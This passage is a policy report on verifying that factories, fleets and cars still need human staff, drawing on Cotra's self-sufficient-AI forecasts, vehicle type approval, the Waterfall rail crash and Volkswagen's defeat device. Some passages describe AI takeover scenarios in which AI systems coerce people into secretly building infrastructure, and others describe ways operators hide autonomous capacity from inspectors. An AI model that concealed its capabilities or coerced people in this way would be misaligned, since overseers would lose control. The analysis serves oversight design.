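# Verifying that automated facilities still need people: type approval, inspection and staff-withdrawal tests

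## What it means to verify that a facility needs people

An autonomy limit is a legal cap on how much a facility or machine may do without people. Some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) want such limits for factories, data centres and fleets of robots. No law yet requires a regulator to check that a site depends on its staff, but a limit would be hard to enforce without that check.

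Suppose the law bans plants that can run without people, and an operator tells the regulator that its plant needs 40 people on every shift. The regulator can easily count 40 people at the gate, but the count does not show whether the plant would stop if they all went home. The operator probably knows, or could find out in a weekend. It may also have good reason to keep quiet, since a plant that can run alone is cheaper to run but illegal.

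### Why some people want a limit

Much of the worry concerns AI systems that no longer need people. Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, defines this condition in *Self-sufficient AI* (2026). Her definition covers a population of AI systems together with the chips they run on, the industry that makes and powers those chips, and the robots that keep the industry going. The population is self-sufficient if the AIs would go on copying themselves indefinitely even if every human died tomorrow. A staff-withdrawal test takes some or all people out of a running facility and records what happens to its output. Cotra's definition is in effect the same test, done as a thought experiment on the whole economy.

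Cotra chose this milestone because it bears directly on the most extreme kind of AI takeover. AI systems that killed everyone before they could maintain their own power stations would also destroy themselves. Cotra offers her definition as a forecasting target and proposes no rule, but the case for a cap follows fairly naturally. As long as AI systems need people to keep the power running, people have some hold over them, and a law could preserve that hold by preserving the need.

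Requiring facilities to need people would be an incomplete safeguard. Cotra thinks it plausible that AI systems could take control of the world while still relying on people for key physical work, and that they could manipulate or coerce some people into building the missing infrastructure, perhaps in secret. A cap on automation would also sacrifice some of the benefits of cheap, abundant physical labour. *The Industrial Explosion*, by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, lists relief from hunger and disease among the possible benefits.

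How urgent this is depends on when AI could do without people, and forecasts differ. Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation with Cotra in the magazine *Asterisk*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee puts the chance of it happening within 20 years below 10%. His median is 50 years, and he gives a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens. His doubts come from years of reporting on robots and self-driving cars. Sidewalk delivery robots that looked ready to him six years earlier had spread far more slowly than he expected. Humanoid robots have poor hands and break down, and one that needs factory repairs every week can't replace a human body that can work for decades.

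For a regulator, what happens on the way to full self-sufficiency matters more than who is right about its date. Cotra suggests weaker milestones, based on how many people a given population of AIs needs and whether those people must be experts or could be unskilled workers wearing head cameras and following an AI's instructions through earpieces. She asks Lee about an AI population that a thousand such workers could sustain. Lee accepts the general picture and thinks it could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything, but he rejects the number and says tens of millions. If a mine in Chile supplies something essential, somebody has to be there to do the 1% of the job that the machines can't.

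Cotra guesses that today's AIs also need tens of millions of people, and she would like someone to map the whole production chain and track the number as it shrinks. Once it falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors would be enough to keep the AIs running. An autonomy limit would have to work during the ambiguous period she expects, when people still do odd tasks throughout the chain and nobody can be sure how replaceable they are.

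Forethought describes a similar path in stages. AI systems begin by directing human workers, who might wear phones with cameras and microphones and receive advice in real time. Forethought estimates, with considerable uncertainty, that this could raise physical output about tenfold. Because people can only work so efficiently, demand then pushes firms towards fully autonomous robot factories, including factories that make more robots. Forethought estimates that the robot population would initially take between about a year and a few years to double. If that is even roughly right, a finding that a site depends on its staff could go out of date between annual visits.

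Forethought's main concern is speed. A country that led in robotics could gain a decisive military and economic advantage over the others, and many routes to AI takeover involve new physical infrastructure under AI control. Both are reasons to find out which factories can run without people. The takeover risk gives a country a reason to accept a limit on its own factories, but the fear that a rival would cheat and gain the advantage gives it a reason to refuse.

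### Dependence as a curve

"Needs people" is too vague to test, so this report defines a facility's human dependence by how its output changes without them. Let Q₀ be the facility's normal output and Q(t) its output t hours after the last person leaves. For a chosen threshold θ, such as 0.5, and a time window T, the facility is human-dependent if Q(t) drops below θQ₀ before T ends.

Both choices strongly affect the result. If a machine shop's evening shift loads enough metal for 16 hours of cutting and then goes home, the shop looks autonomous over an 8-hour window but is dependent over a 48-hour one, even though the shop itself is the same. The loaded metal is a buffer, meaning stock, loaded parts or stored energy that keeps a facility going for a while after people leave. A window shorter than the time the buffer lasts shows only that the buffer has not run out.

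A very long window fails in the opposite way. Cotra's window is indefinite, which would require repairs at first, then replacement of worn-out equipment, then mining and chip-making, and eventually new sources of energy and materials as the old ones run short. That suits a question about the survival of a civilisation, but hardly any single factory could pass, because factories buy their spare parts from other factories. A cap written this way would treat a plant that runs unattended for a month the same as one that needs constant staffing. A law about individual plants needs a finite window, probably days or weeks.

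Verifying that a facility needs people also requires a boundary around the facility. Clara Collier, who moderated the conversation between Cotra and Lee, asked how anybody could separate the chips and energy that support AI from the mining, logistics and thousands of components upstream. A single plant raises the same difficulty. If the staff leave but a human driver still delivers steel every morning, the law could treat the plant as having lost its people or not, as long as it says which in advance.

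Output can fall and then recover. In Cotra's example, people still maintain the power plants when everyone dies, and the AIs may struggle to build the robots they need, or they may find a creative way round the problem. A plant that stops for a day and then resumes at 80% has crossed the threshold, but it would be odd to call it simply dependent. An inspector should therefore record the whole output curve, not only the first dip.

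The other refinement is to ask how many people the facility needs. Let N be the smallest staff that keeps output above the threshold throughout the window. The operator with 40 people per shift is claiming that N is 40, which is a much stronger claim than that N is above zero. N might actually be six. Cotra applies the same question to the whole economy, asking how many humans could drop dead today without affecting the AIs.

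### Real and imposed dependence

Two plants can have identical curves for different reasons. In one, people load the furnace by hand and no machine on the site can do it. This is real dependence, because the plant cannot run without people, whatever its operator does. In the other, robots load the furnace, but the control system halts everything unless somebody presses a button every half hour. This is imposed dependence, because the plant could run without people but somebody has set it to stop when they are absent.

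The law already makes some machines depend on a link to a supervisor. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which covers machinery, defines autonomous mobile machinery as mobile machinery with a mode in which it handles all its essential safety functions without constant interaction with an operator. Where relevant, such a machine must have a supervisory function, a remote link through which a supervisor can receive alerts and give a few limited orders, such as stop. The machine must be unable to operate when that function is inactive. However, an active link does not prove that anybody is watching the screen.

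Whether imposed dependence should satisfy an autonomy limit depends on the limit's purpose. If the limit is meant to prevent accidents in an empty building, a reliable interlock (a device that blocks operation until some condition holds) may be enough. If it is meant to stop an AI system or a hostile government from running the plant without its workers, it matters who can remove the interlock and how quickly. An interlock that someone could disable in an afternoon by changing software is a weak barrier against either.

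One weakness of real dependence is that it can rest on the unwritten knowledge of a plant's staff. Lee imagines every employee of the semiconductor industry vanishing, with all the machines and textbooks left in place. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because too much of the craft is tacit, such as which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular fault. Cotra replies that firms will train AI systems on this knowledge because automating it is profitable, and that more capable systems will be able to work out unfamiliar tasks by trial and error. If she is right, a plant could stop depending on people without receiving any new machines, and an inspector who looked only at equipment would miss the change.

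A claim that a facility needs people whatever its operator does must have a time limit, since an operator with enough money and a few years could automate almost anything. The useful claim is that, with its present equipment, software and know-how, the plant cannot run without people, and that its operator could not change that before the next inspection.

### Why a stopped plant proves little

A plant that keeps running after its staff leave can run without them, but one that stops does not necessarily need them. This is the main difficulty in verifying that a facility needs people.

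A plant can run without people if at least one way of setting it up keeps output above the threshold. A single successful run proves this, provided the inspector has ruled out buffers and outside help. A plant needs people if no such setup exists. A run that ends in a stoppage rules out only the setup the operator chose for that run.

Verifying that a facility needs people is harder than ordinary certification, which mostly proves abilities, such as a car's ability to brake within a set distance or a lift's ability to hold its rated load. An applicant for ordinary certification passes by performing, so it tries as hard as it can. Under an autonomy limit, the applicant passes if the facility fails to run without people, and it can easily fake that failure.

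Safety law also contains many negative requirements. The European Union, for instance, requires that a machine must not start unexpectedly. Trials alone cannot prove this, so engineers also use the design to show which faults could cause a start and what blocks each one. A similar argument could in principle show that a facility needs people, for example because nothing on the site can lift a 30-kilogram part off the floor, so a person has to. But an engineer arguing that a machine is safe usually has the full drawings and the maker's cooperation, while an inspector looking for hidden autonomous capacity (an undeclared ability to run without people) must allow for the possibility that the drawings are incomplete.

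Operators could hide such capacity in three main ways:

1. They can switch it off. The robots stand in a store room, or the software that would coordinate them sits on a server behind a disabled setting. A staff-withdrawal test then produces an honest-looking stoppage.
2. They can keep people on site who have nothing necessary to do. Forty workers watch screens or press buttons that a timer could press.
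3. They can move the work to remote operators. The building may be nearly empty, and the operator says that people in another city run it.

Idle staff are the easiest to expose, at least in theory, because removing them barely changes output. An operator who expects this would add an interlock that stops the line when the workers leave, so that their jobs seem necessary.

Even without any deceit, a plant may employ people it could do without. Forethought expects that, late in the process, people will do only the tasks where they have a strong comparative advantage, meaning tasks where using them is still relatively worthwhile. Those workers would be busy all day, but some would be there because they are cheaper than robots, and the plant could run without them at a higher cost. Lee makes a similar point about today's factories, where it is often cheaper to pay a person to set a box of parts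 beside a simple machine than to buy a robot that can walk. Watching people work hard is therefore poor evidence that a plant needs them.

Remote work can mislead a test of whether a plant needs people in either direction. If the inspector empties the building but leaves the network connected, people elsewhere may keep the plant running, and it will look autonomous when it isn't. An operator may also claim that remote staff make the decisions when a program has been making them for months, and from inside the plant, a command from a person can look identical to one from a program. With AI-directed labour, people on the floor do necessary work by hand while an AI elsewhere makes every decision, so a headcount would record the workers but miss the AI's control.

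### What existing checks assess

Regulators already have terms for different ways of checking claims. Conformity assessment is the general term for any formal check that a product, process or site meets stated requirements. Under type approval, an authority tests samples of a design and, if they pass, allows the maker to sell the product, on the assumption that later copies will match. An inspection is an examination of a particular site or item at a particular time. In an audit, an assessor goes through an organisation's procedures and records to see whether it does what it says. In market surveillance, authorities check products already on the market and can order repairs or a recall.

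Type approval is least suited to enforcing an autonomy limit on whole factories, because factories are rarely identical and their owners alter them all the time. It is better suited to a robot model that a firm sells by the thousand.

The European Union's machinery rules use most of these methods. Manufacturers assess most machines themselves. For categories the law treats as posing a serious risk, they may have to use a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to carry out assessments. The notified body can examine a sample of the type, assess the maker's quality system or verify a single unit. Machines that rely on self-evolving machine learning for their safety functions are on the strictest list. After sale, national authorities must evaluate a product if they have sufficient reason to believe it presents a risk.

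The regulation protects the health and safety of people and, where appropriate, domestic animals, property and the environment. It treats autonomy as a source of hazard, so a self-evolving machine, for example, must not act beyond its defined task and movement space. Its definition of machinery includes an assembly of machines that works as an integral whole, so it can cover a production line. But the assessment would not measure how many people the line needs, so a line that needs 40 people and one that runs all night in an empty building could both pass. The regulation would also be of little help with a data centre, because servers and other information technology equipment mostly fall under separate European rules on electrical and radio equipment.

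The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a 2006 directive. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), part of a package that simplifies the EU's AI rules, came into force on 27 July 2026 and did not change that date. It instructs the European Commission to add requirements for high-risk AI to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. According to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a notice from EUROGIP, a French body that deals with occupational risks, this makes the Machinery Regulation the primary framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine.

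The machinery rules could help an inspector looking for software that an operator has switched off. Machines must identify the software they need to operate safely and collect evidence of changes to it, and a log of safety-software versions must remain available for five years after each upload. But these records might omit the software that would let a plant run without its staff, since scheduling and material handling need not be safety functions. Authorities may demand the log only to check conformity with the health and safety requirements, so an inspector would need a new legal power to demand it as evidence of hidden autonomous capacity.

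## Vehicle type approval and the unresponsive driver

As part of type approval, European regulators already test what a car does when its driver stops driving. These tests remove the driver's input and time what the car does next, so each is a staff-withdrawal test in which the driver is the only member of staff.

### How a type of car gets approved

The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) administers a 1958 agreement under which countries write common technical rules for vehicles and accept one another's approvals. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers driver control assistance systems, which steer a car and control its speed for long stretches while the driver stays responsible. These systems are level 2 on the usual 0-to-5 scale of driving automation.

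A manufacturer applies to one country's approval authority and submits a vehicle that represents the type, with a file explaining the system's basic design and how it connects to the rest of the car. A technical service, which is a test organisation designated by the authority, carries out the approval tests. If the type meets the requirements, the authority must approve it and give it a number, but it first checks that the manufacturer has a way to keep later cars the same as the sample.

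The assessment combines an audit of the manufacturer's documents, physical tests on a track and on public roads, and monitoring of the cars in use, which the manufacturer does itself. The manufacturer also declares the outline of the system's design, which helps the authority decide what to test. A firm hiding autonomous capacity would therefore help choose the tests meant to find that capacity.

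Regulation 171 words its requirements according to how easily they can be tested. It uses "the system shall" for properties an inspector can check in every trial. It uses "the system shall be designed to" where performance is difficult to verify directly, and the authority then looks mainly at the design, for example by analysing the control strategy. The duty to keep the driver engaged is worded in this second way.

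### Warnings when hands or eyes leave the task

The system may switch on only if the driver is in the seat with the belt fastened and the car can monitor the driver's attention. It then monitors whether the driver's hands leave the steering wheel and whether their eyes leave the parts of the scene that matter for driving, which don't include the dashboard.

If the eyes wander at more than 10 km/h, the car must ask for them back within 5 seconds. It must step up the request, with a sound or a vibration, no more than 3 seconds later. Within another 5 seconds it must tell the driver to take over the controls at once. If the driver still does not respond, the car must begin a safe stop no later than 10 seconds after the stepped-up request. For hands the sequence is slower, and the car can hold back the first request for up to 5 extra seconds while it can confirm that the driver is looking at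 the road. Adding up the limits in the original version of the regulation gives the latest moment for each stage, counted from when the hands or eyes leave:

| Stage | Eyes off the road | Hands off the wheel | Hands off, eyes on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| First request | 5 s | 5 s | 10 s |
| Stepped-up request | 8 s | 15 s | 20 s |
| Order to take control | 13 s | no limit set | no limit set |
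| Car begins to stop | 18 s | 25 s | 30 s |

A manufacturer may warn sooner or skip stages. At 130 km/h, a car that used the full 18 seconds would cover about 650 metres with nobody watching the road before it began to stop.

If a car's system can propose lane changes for the driver to confirm, it must also be able to move to a slower lane or the emergency lane while braking to a stop on a motorway, where this is possible and safe. A driver who causes more than one of these stops cannot use the system again until the car is next started.

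In the terms of the previous section, the car's output stays normal for up to 18 or 30 seconds and then falls to zero. With any threshold above zero and a window of a few minutes, the car is human-dependent. But it stops because the manufacturer programmed it to, and stopping takes some of the skill that the driver is supposed to provide. For example, a car that parks itself on the hard shoulder may have to find a gap and cross a lane of motorway traffic without the driver's help.

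The check on the driver is also indirect. UNECE acknowledges in the regulation's introduction that the system looks for physical signs of disengagement and cannot directly assess whether the driver is mentally engaged. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group, criticises the same limitation in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026). It adds that people become less attentive as the system gets better, so the driver may contribute less while the camera still records their eyes facing forward.

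### Automated lane keeping

UN Regulation 157, which UNECE's members adopted in 2020, covers automated lane keeping on motorway-like roads, a form of level 3 automation. While the system is on, the car drives and the driver may attend to something else, but must be able to take over on request.

A transition demand is the car's request that the driver take back control. The car issues one when it is about to leave the conditions it can handle, or when the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unfastens the belt. It must escalate the demand within 4 seconds, with a vibration or similar signal, and keep driving in the meantime. If nobody takes over, it begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, slowing to a standstill with its hazard lights on. Except after a severe failure, this manoeuvre may not start until 10 seconds after the demand. The car should normally brake no harder than 4 metres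 per second squared, so a stop from 130 km/h takes at least 9 seconds more.

The regulation also covers a driver who falls asleep. The car monitors the driver for signs of availability, such as blinking, deliberate head or body movements, or use of the controls. It must treat the driver as unavailable unless it has detected at least two of these signs in the last 30 seconds. It then gives a warning, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it must issue a transition demand. Including the 10-second wait, nearly a minute can pass between the driver's last sign of availability and the start of the stop.

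These tests provide more information than Regulation 171 about what the car can do alone. A car that passes has shown that it can handle motorway traffic without help for at least the length of the demand, and then stop. The tests establish only this minimum, so a car that could drive on for another 500 kilometres would get the same result. Neither regulation needs to measure the maximum, which an autonomy limit would require.

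### The Dutch approval of Tesla's system

The RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) Supervised on 10 April 2026. The system steers, brakes and accelerates on most kinds of road, and drivers may take their hands off the wheel.

The original Regulation 171 left its section on hands-off driving blank. Amendments that a UN working party endorsed in January 2026 allow hands-off driving only on motorways, according to ETSC, so Tesla's system did not fit the ordinary rules. The Next Web's *The Netherlands becomes the first European country to approve Tesla's FSD Supervised* (2026) describes the Dutch decision as an approval under Regulation 171, but the decision also relied on a European Union (EU) procedure for new technology that conflicts with existing requirements. According to the Finnish transport agency, Traficom (2026), the applicant must show at least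 the same level of safety as those requirements provide. Tesla needed other exemptions because its software works as a single unit, while the law assumes separate functions that can be assessed one at a time.

The work took more than 18 months. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* reports more than 1,000 test runs by the authority itself and over 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads, including in busy cities and extreme weather. RDW also used data from 1.8 million kilometres driven with the system in Europe. The Next Web puts the distance at 1.6 million kilometres and also reports 4,500 track tests and 13,000 ride-alongs by Tesla, and more than 400 separate requirements. RDW compared the driving data with figures for recent Tesla models without the system, and its specialists reviewed Tesla's statistics.

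Driver monitoring is the core of the safety argument. RDW explains that sensors track where the driver is looking and whether the driver's hands are free to steer. An inattentive driver gets a series of signals and must show the system that they are paying attention. A driver who repeatedly fails to do so temporarily loses access to the system. According to The Next Web, the system hands back the steering if the driver ignores the alerts, and brings the car to a controlled stop if the driver still doesn't respond.

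A few days after the approval, ETSC wrote to the RDW to ask how the system judges that hands are available and whether it requires one hand or both. The answers, which would help show how much the car needs its driver, were not public. The RDW notes that manufacturers share commercially sensitive information during type approval, so it cannot always give details.

After the approval, the RDW told Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly. By June nearly 40,000 cars had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands with the system, "without any relevant incidents" in the RDW's words. The statement doesn't define a relevant incident.

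The News International's *Tesla FSD Europe approval faces safety doubts* summarises a Reuters investigation in which seven traffic-safety researchers criticised Tesla's figures. Tesla had compared cars driven by its own professional engineers with cars driven by ordinary owners. The engineers' sample was too small to compare crash rates, so Tesla used substitutes such as hard braking and horn use, some of which the researchers considered poor signs of danger. Reuters also obtained emails in which Tesla disputed a €365,000 invoice for five months of the RDW's work, and the RDW proposed a less thorough review. The RDW replied that it assesses all manufacturers objectively and independently. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the RDW reduced its review, or by how much, but the episode shows that a large applicant can put pressure on the authority that tests it.

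Other EU countries may recognise the Dutch approval before the EU decides. As of 25 November 2026, Antena 3's *Sistemul Tesla care permite mașinilor să vireze, să frâneze și să accelereze* lists twelve countries where the system is legal: the Netherlands, Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark, Belgium, Slovenia, Czechia, Croatia, Slovakia, Latvia, Finland and Italy. A committee of member states has met twice without voting and may vote on 15 December. EU approval needs the votes of at least 15 of the 27 states, representing 65% of the EU's population.

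Germany has promised its support, while France will not authorise the system as it stands, according to TechCentral.ie's *Tesla's Christmas wish*. If the vote fails, the Dutch approval would lapse after six months, along with the national approvals based on it. *Tesla Assisted Driving* (Jakobi, 2026) reports that the European Commission still expects safety changes before it can authorise the system across the EU.

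Tesla has already made several changes to its driver-assistance system, now called Tesla Assisted Driving. Drivers could once set it to exceed the speed limit by up to 50%, but Tesla Mag's *De +50 % à +10 %* (2026) reports that the margin is now 10% at most. An update that the RDW approved on 16 November warns inattentive drivers earlier and requires hands on the wheel above 130 km/h, according to Playtech's *Tesla îți cere mâinile pe volan peste 130 km/h în Europa*. A driver who looks away during a manoeuvre now gets a full strike, and strikes count towards losing access to the system.

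### Set to need a driver, or unable to drive without one

The RDW's approval shows that Tesla has set the car to need a driver, but not that the car would be unable to drive without one. The RDW did not set out to establish that. Under the law, it had to judge whether the car and an attentive driver together are safe enough.

There is good evidence that the dependence on the driver is at least partly imposed. The November update increased the attention required of drivers, and Tesla can send such updates over the air. The settings are looser in the United States. UA.News' *Dutch regulator approves stricter Tesla driver monitoring* reports that American drivers have been free to keep their hands off the wheel at any speed since 2024, and that Tesla has recently relaxed its reminders there. How soon a car warns a driver who looks at a phone is largely the manufacturer's choice, within the limits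 the local regulator will accept.

Drivers who evade the monitoring also provide some evidence. Popa (2026), in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*, reports that a US congressman has asked the federal road safety agency whether Tesla's driver monitoring works. If the system was on in the filmed cars, each film shows a crude staff-withdrawal test, in which the human contributed nothing for a while and the car kept going. The films are a biased sample, though, because people are unlikely to film a sleeping driver whose car has already stopped.

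Tesla's driverless service in the United States is the most direct comparison. The company began offering rides in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, using Model Y cars with an employee in the passenger seat, and began running some without the employee in January 2026. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, said at the June launch that these were unmodified factory cars with a newer version of the software. Tesla has since started production of a robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals, according to stol.it's *Tesla verabschiedet sich in Europa vom Namen „Full Self-Driving“*, but that is a different vehicle and offers little evidence about the cars Dutch owners already have.

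If Musk's account is right, the hardware in a recent European Model Y is close to that in the driverless cars in Austin. The Dutch approval covers only Tesla's latest generation of hardware, which the Austin cars also use. However, RDW states that the European and American software versions are not comparable one-to-one. The Austin service also keeps to a limited area, and remote staff can help a car in difficulty, so it does not run entirely without people. A recent Tesla in Europe therefore probably has the sensors and the computer to drive unattended in some places, and a software update might be most of what it lacks. An inspector who had only the approval file could not confirm or rule this out.

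The car still makes mistakes that a person has to catch. Traficom calls monitoring and intervention by the driver the system's primary means of managing risk, and points out that Tesla's manual warns of sudden, unexpected manoeuvres. In June the agency was still asking whether drivers could reliably take back control on a slippery road, when their hands must first reach a wheel that may already be turning. Finland recognised the approval in November. If drivers have to step in every few hundred kilometres to prevent a crash, the car does depend on them for safety.

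Whether the car needs a driver therefore depends on how its output is measured. It may not need one to cover most of a journey, but it may need one badly to keep its crash rate acceptable. A road safety regulator rightly takes crashes into account. For an autonomy limit, the distance the car can cover without a driver may matter more, because the operator the limit is meant to stop, such as a hostile government or an AI system acting against its owners, might tolerate a crash rate that no regulator would license. A delivery fleet could keep operating even if it lost one van in every thousand trips.

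It would help to know how far the car travels, on average, before a driver has to prevent an accident. The RDW's data from 1.8 million kilometres should include something like this figure, since the engineers in those cars must sometimes have taken over. An authority checking an autonomy limit could ask for it in the same file. The authority would have to remember that in this case the manufacturer gains by reporting many takeovers, and that test drivers can take over whenever they like.

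### Approval for cars with no driver

UN Regulation 185, which UNECE's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted on 24 June 2026, covers automated driving systems. These perform the whole driving task for sustained periods under conditions the manufacturer specifies. Because there is no driver to fall back on, there is no sequence of warnings to time. The manufacturer must present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough in those conditions. Assessors audit the case and the organisation behind it, and the manufacturer must report on how the cars perform in service.

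A firm that applies under Regulation 185 has no reason to hide that its car can do without people, and a regulator enforcing a cap could treat the application as close to an admission that it can. The regulator would learn nothing from the regulation about a firm that has the same ability but doesn't apply.

The line between the two kinds of approval is also less clear than the definitions suggest. According to minutes reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026), the UN working party that prepares these rules met in January 2026 to consider amendments to Regulation 171 that extend hands-off driving and let the car begin manoeuvres without the driver prompting it. Norway's representative welcomed the stricter driver monitoring but said that these extensions might bring assistance systems too close to automated driving. China and Norway also asked for evidence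 that the earlier versions were safe enough. The chair of the drafting group replied that each round of amendments was meant to add new uses, not to respond to safety problems. The working party adopted the draft and sent it on for a vote in June.

Norway's concern was about road safety, but it applies at least as strongly to a limit on autonomy. Which regulation covers a car depends largely on the role its maker gives the driver. Two cars with the same sensors and nearly the same software could fall under different regulations, one with a driver who must watch the road and the other with no one in the driver's seat. A cap that only banned Regulation 185 vehicles would still allow the first car, which a software update could turn into the second.

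### The pedal at Waterfall

Railways have used machines that stop without a person for far longer than carmakers have. A dead-man device is a handle or pedal that the driver must keep holding, so that the train brakes if the driver collapses. This is the simplest form of imposed dependence, because a train under power would otherwise keep moving without a driver.

On 31 January 2003 a four-car commuter train derailed on a curve near Waterfall, south of Sydney. The driver and six passengers died. A New South Wales special commission of inquiry under Peter McInerney found that the driver had suffered a heart attack at the controls. The train had kept accelerating and entered the curve, which had a 60 km/h limit, at about 117 km/h.

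The train had a dead-man pedal that should have applied the brakes when the driver lost consciousness. The inquiry concluded that the brakes did not apply because the weight of his legs had kept the pedal down. He was a heavy man, and when slumped in his seat he pressed on it about as firmly as a healthy driver would. A guard on board could have applied an emergency brake but did not do so in time.

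The obvious acceptance test for such a pedal is for a healthy person to drive the train, lift a foot and check that the brakes come on. The Waterfall pedal would have passed this test every time. The test shows that releasing the pedal stops the train, but the passengers' safety also depended on a collapsed driver releasing it. To check that, the railway would have needed to try the pedal with limp legs of various weights, in the postures people fall into. The inquiry also found that the railway had warning of the weakness years earlier and left the pedal in use.

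Tesla's cabin camera is a much better instrument than a pedal, but it too measures attention indirectly. The RDW wants an attentive driver, and the camera detects where the driver is looking, much as the pedal detected pressure when the railway wanted a conscious driver. If a legal limit on factories relied on such interlocks, an inspector would have to test them with the wrong person, or nobody, in the operator's place. Otherwise a weight on a pedal could stand in for a worker, whether or not the operator intended it.

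Many railways add a vigilance device, which sounds at intervals and applies the brakes unless the driver responds. Dead weight cannot reset the device, but a cheap timer wired to its button could, and so might a driver who has learned to press the button while half asleep.

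## Volkswagen's emissions software and the limits of a fixed test

Unlike the pedal at Waterfall, Volkswagen's software was designed by its engineers to mislead a test. For years American regulators approved the company's diesel cars because the cars ran clean in the laboratory. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that harm the lungs and help to form smog. The approval process did not find the software, and the first evidence came from university researchers who measured the cars outside the laboratory.

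### How the cars passed

In the United States, a manufacturer needs a certificate of conformity from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it can sell a car, much as it needs type approval in Europe. The California Air Resources Board (CARB) issues its own certificates for that state. An application includes results from published test cycles. In the main cycle, the car sits on rollers while a driver follows a set pattern of speeds for 31 minutes, covering about 18 km and reaching at most 91 km/h.

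The manufacturer must also describe and justify every auxiliary emission control device, meaning any part of the design that senses temperature, speed, gear or another parameter to change how the emission controls work. Such a device can be legitimate, for example if it protects the engine from damage. If it weakens the controls in normal driving without an accepted reason, it is a defeat device, and EPA refuses the certificate.

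Volkswagen therefore already had a duty to declare its software. In the statement of facts attached to its 2017 plea agreement with the Department of Justice, the company admitted that its engineers had instead written software to recognise the official test cycles. They did so around 2006, while designing a new 2-litre diesel for American buyers, after their supervisors realised that the engine could not meet the stricter NOx limit due in 2007 and still attract enough customers. The engineers borrowed the concept from Volkswagen's subsidiary Audi, though one of them warned colleagues in May 2006 not to use Audi's version as it stood because it was "pure" cycle-beating. Volkswagen went on to file applications with signed assurances about emissions, and regulators relied on those assurances to certify the cars.

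Autocar's *VW emissions scandal* quotes the EPA as saying that the software sensed the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. A car on rollers can cover 18 km without anyone turning the steering wheel, which hardly ever happens on a road. When the readings matched the test, the car used settings that Volkswagen called the "dyno calibration", after the dynamometer, or set of rollers. Otherwise it used the "road calibration", which weakened the emission controls. Both modes ran on the same hardware, so an inspector who looked under the car would have found real equipment in working order.

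After approval, American rules also required manufacturers to test cars that had been driven at least 50,000 miles. These tests used rollers and the official driving cycles, so the software could recognise them too.

### Measuring on the road

European researchers had found that diesel cars on the road emitted, on average, four to seven times the European NOx limits. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, commissioned West Virginia University to measure three diesels certified to the tighter American limit to see how they would perform. Thiruvengadam (2019), a member of the university's team, recalls proposing a budget of about $194,000 and receiving about $69,000. He says luck played a major role in what followed.

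In Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, the team describes how it rented two cars from ordinary agencies and got the third from a private owner. The researchers loaded each car with a portable emissions measurement system, which samples the exhaust while the car is moving. They drove up to five routes in and around Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco, and took one car on a trip of nearly 4,000 km between Los Angeles and Seattle. CARB also tested two of the cars on rollers at its own laboratory. The report kept the makes anonymous, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later identified cars A and B as Volkswagens. Average NOx emissions, in grams per kilometre against a limit of 0.043, were:

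| Test | Car A | Car B | Car C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory certification cycle | 0.022 | 0.016 | not tested |
| Los Angeles motorway | 0.61 | 0.34 | 0.05 |
| Los Angeles city streets | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.07 |
| Mountain road | 1.51 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| San Diego city streets | 1.48 | 0.68 | not tested |
| San Francisco city streets | not tested | 0.82 | 0.05 |

Car A emitted roughly 15 to 35 times the limit on the road, and car B between 5 and 20 times, although both had passed easily in the laboratory.

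The team could rule out several innocent explanations. The laboratory cycle includes a cold start, when emissions are highest, whereas the road tests began with warm engines. The portable instruments agreed with CARB's laboratory equipment to within about 10% for NOx. No car showed a fault code. The equipment and people on board made cars A and B about a tenth heavier than in the laboratory, which could not plausibly account for a factor of 15. Car C used the same kind of exhaust treatment as car B and stayed close to the limit except on the mountain road, so the limit was within reach of that technology.

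Even so, Thompson and colleagues did not accuse anyone of cheating. They suggested that car B might have too small a catalyst, or settings meant to save the fluid that neutralises NOx, and they warned against generalising from three cars. An unlucky choice of road could have missed the problem, because car B met the limit on flat stretches between California and Washington with cruise control holding about 120 km/h.

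CARB opened an investigation. Over the following year, according to EPA's notice of violation, Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions. The company recalled cars in December 2014, but CARB tested the repaired cars in the laboratory and on the road and found little improvement. CARB then widened its tests, and none of Volkswagen's explanations fitted the results. EPA and CARB made clear that they would not certify the 2016 diesels until they had an adequate answer. Volkswagen admitted the defeat device in early September 2015, according to CARB's *Air Resources Board rejects VW 2-liter diesel recall plan*, about 16 months after the university published its report.

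The road measurements exposed an anomaly but did not explain it. Volkswagen explained it once regulators could withhold something the company badly wanted. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* gives the number of cars as about 590,000, and the penalties Volkswagen agreed to in January 2017 as $2.8 billion in the criminal case and $1.5 billion in civil ones. Cleaning up the cars took longer. Regulators approved a first modification that same month, for one model year, and in September they rejected one proposed for Passats with manual gearboxes.

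### What regulators changed

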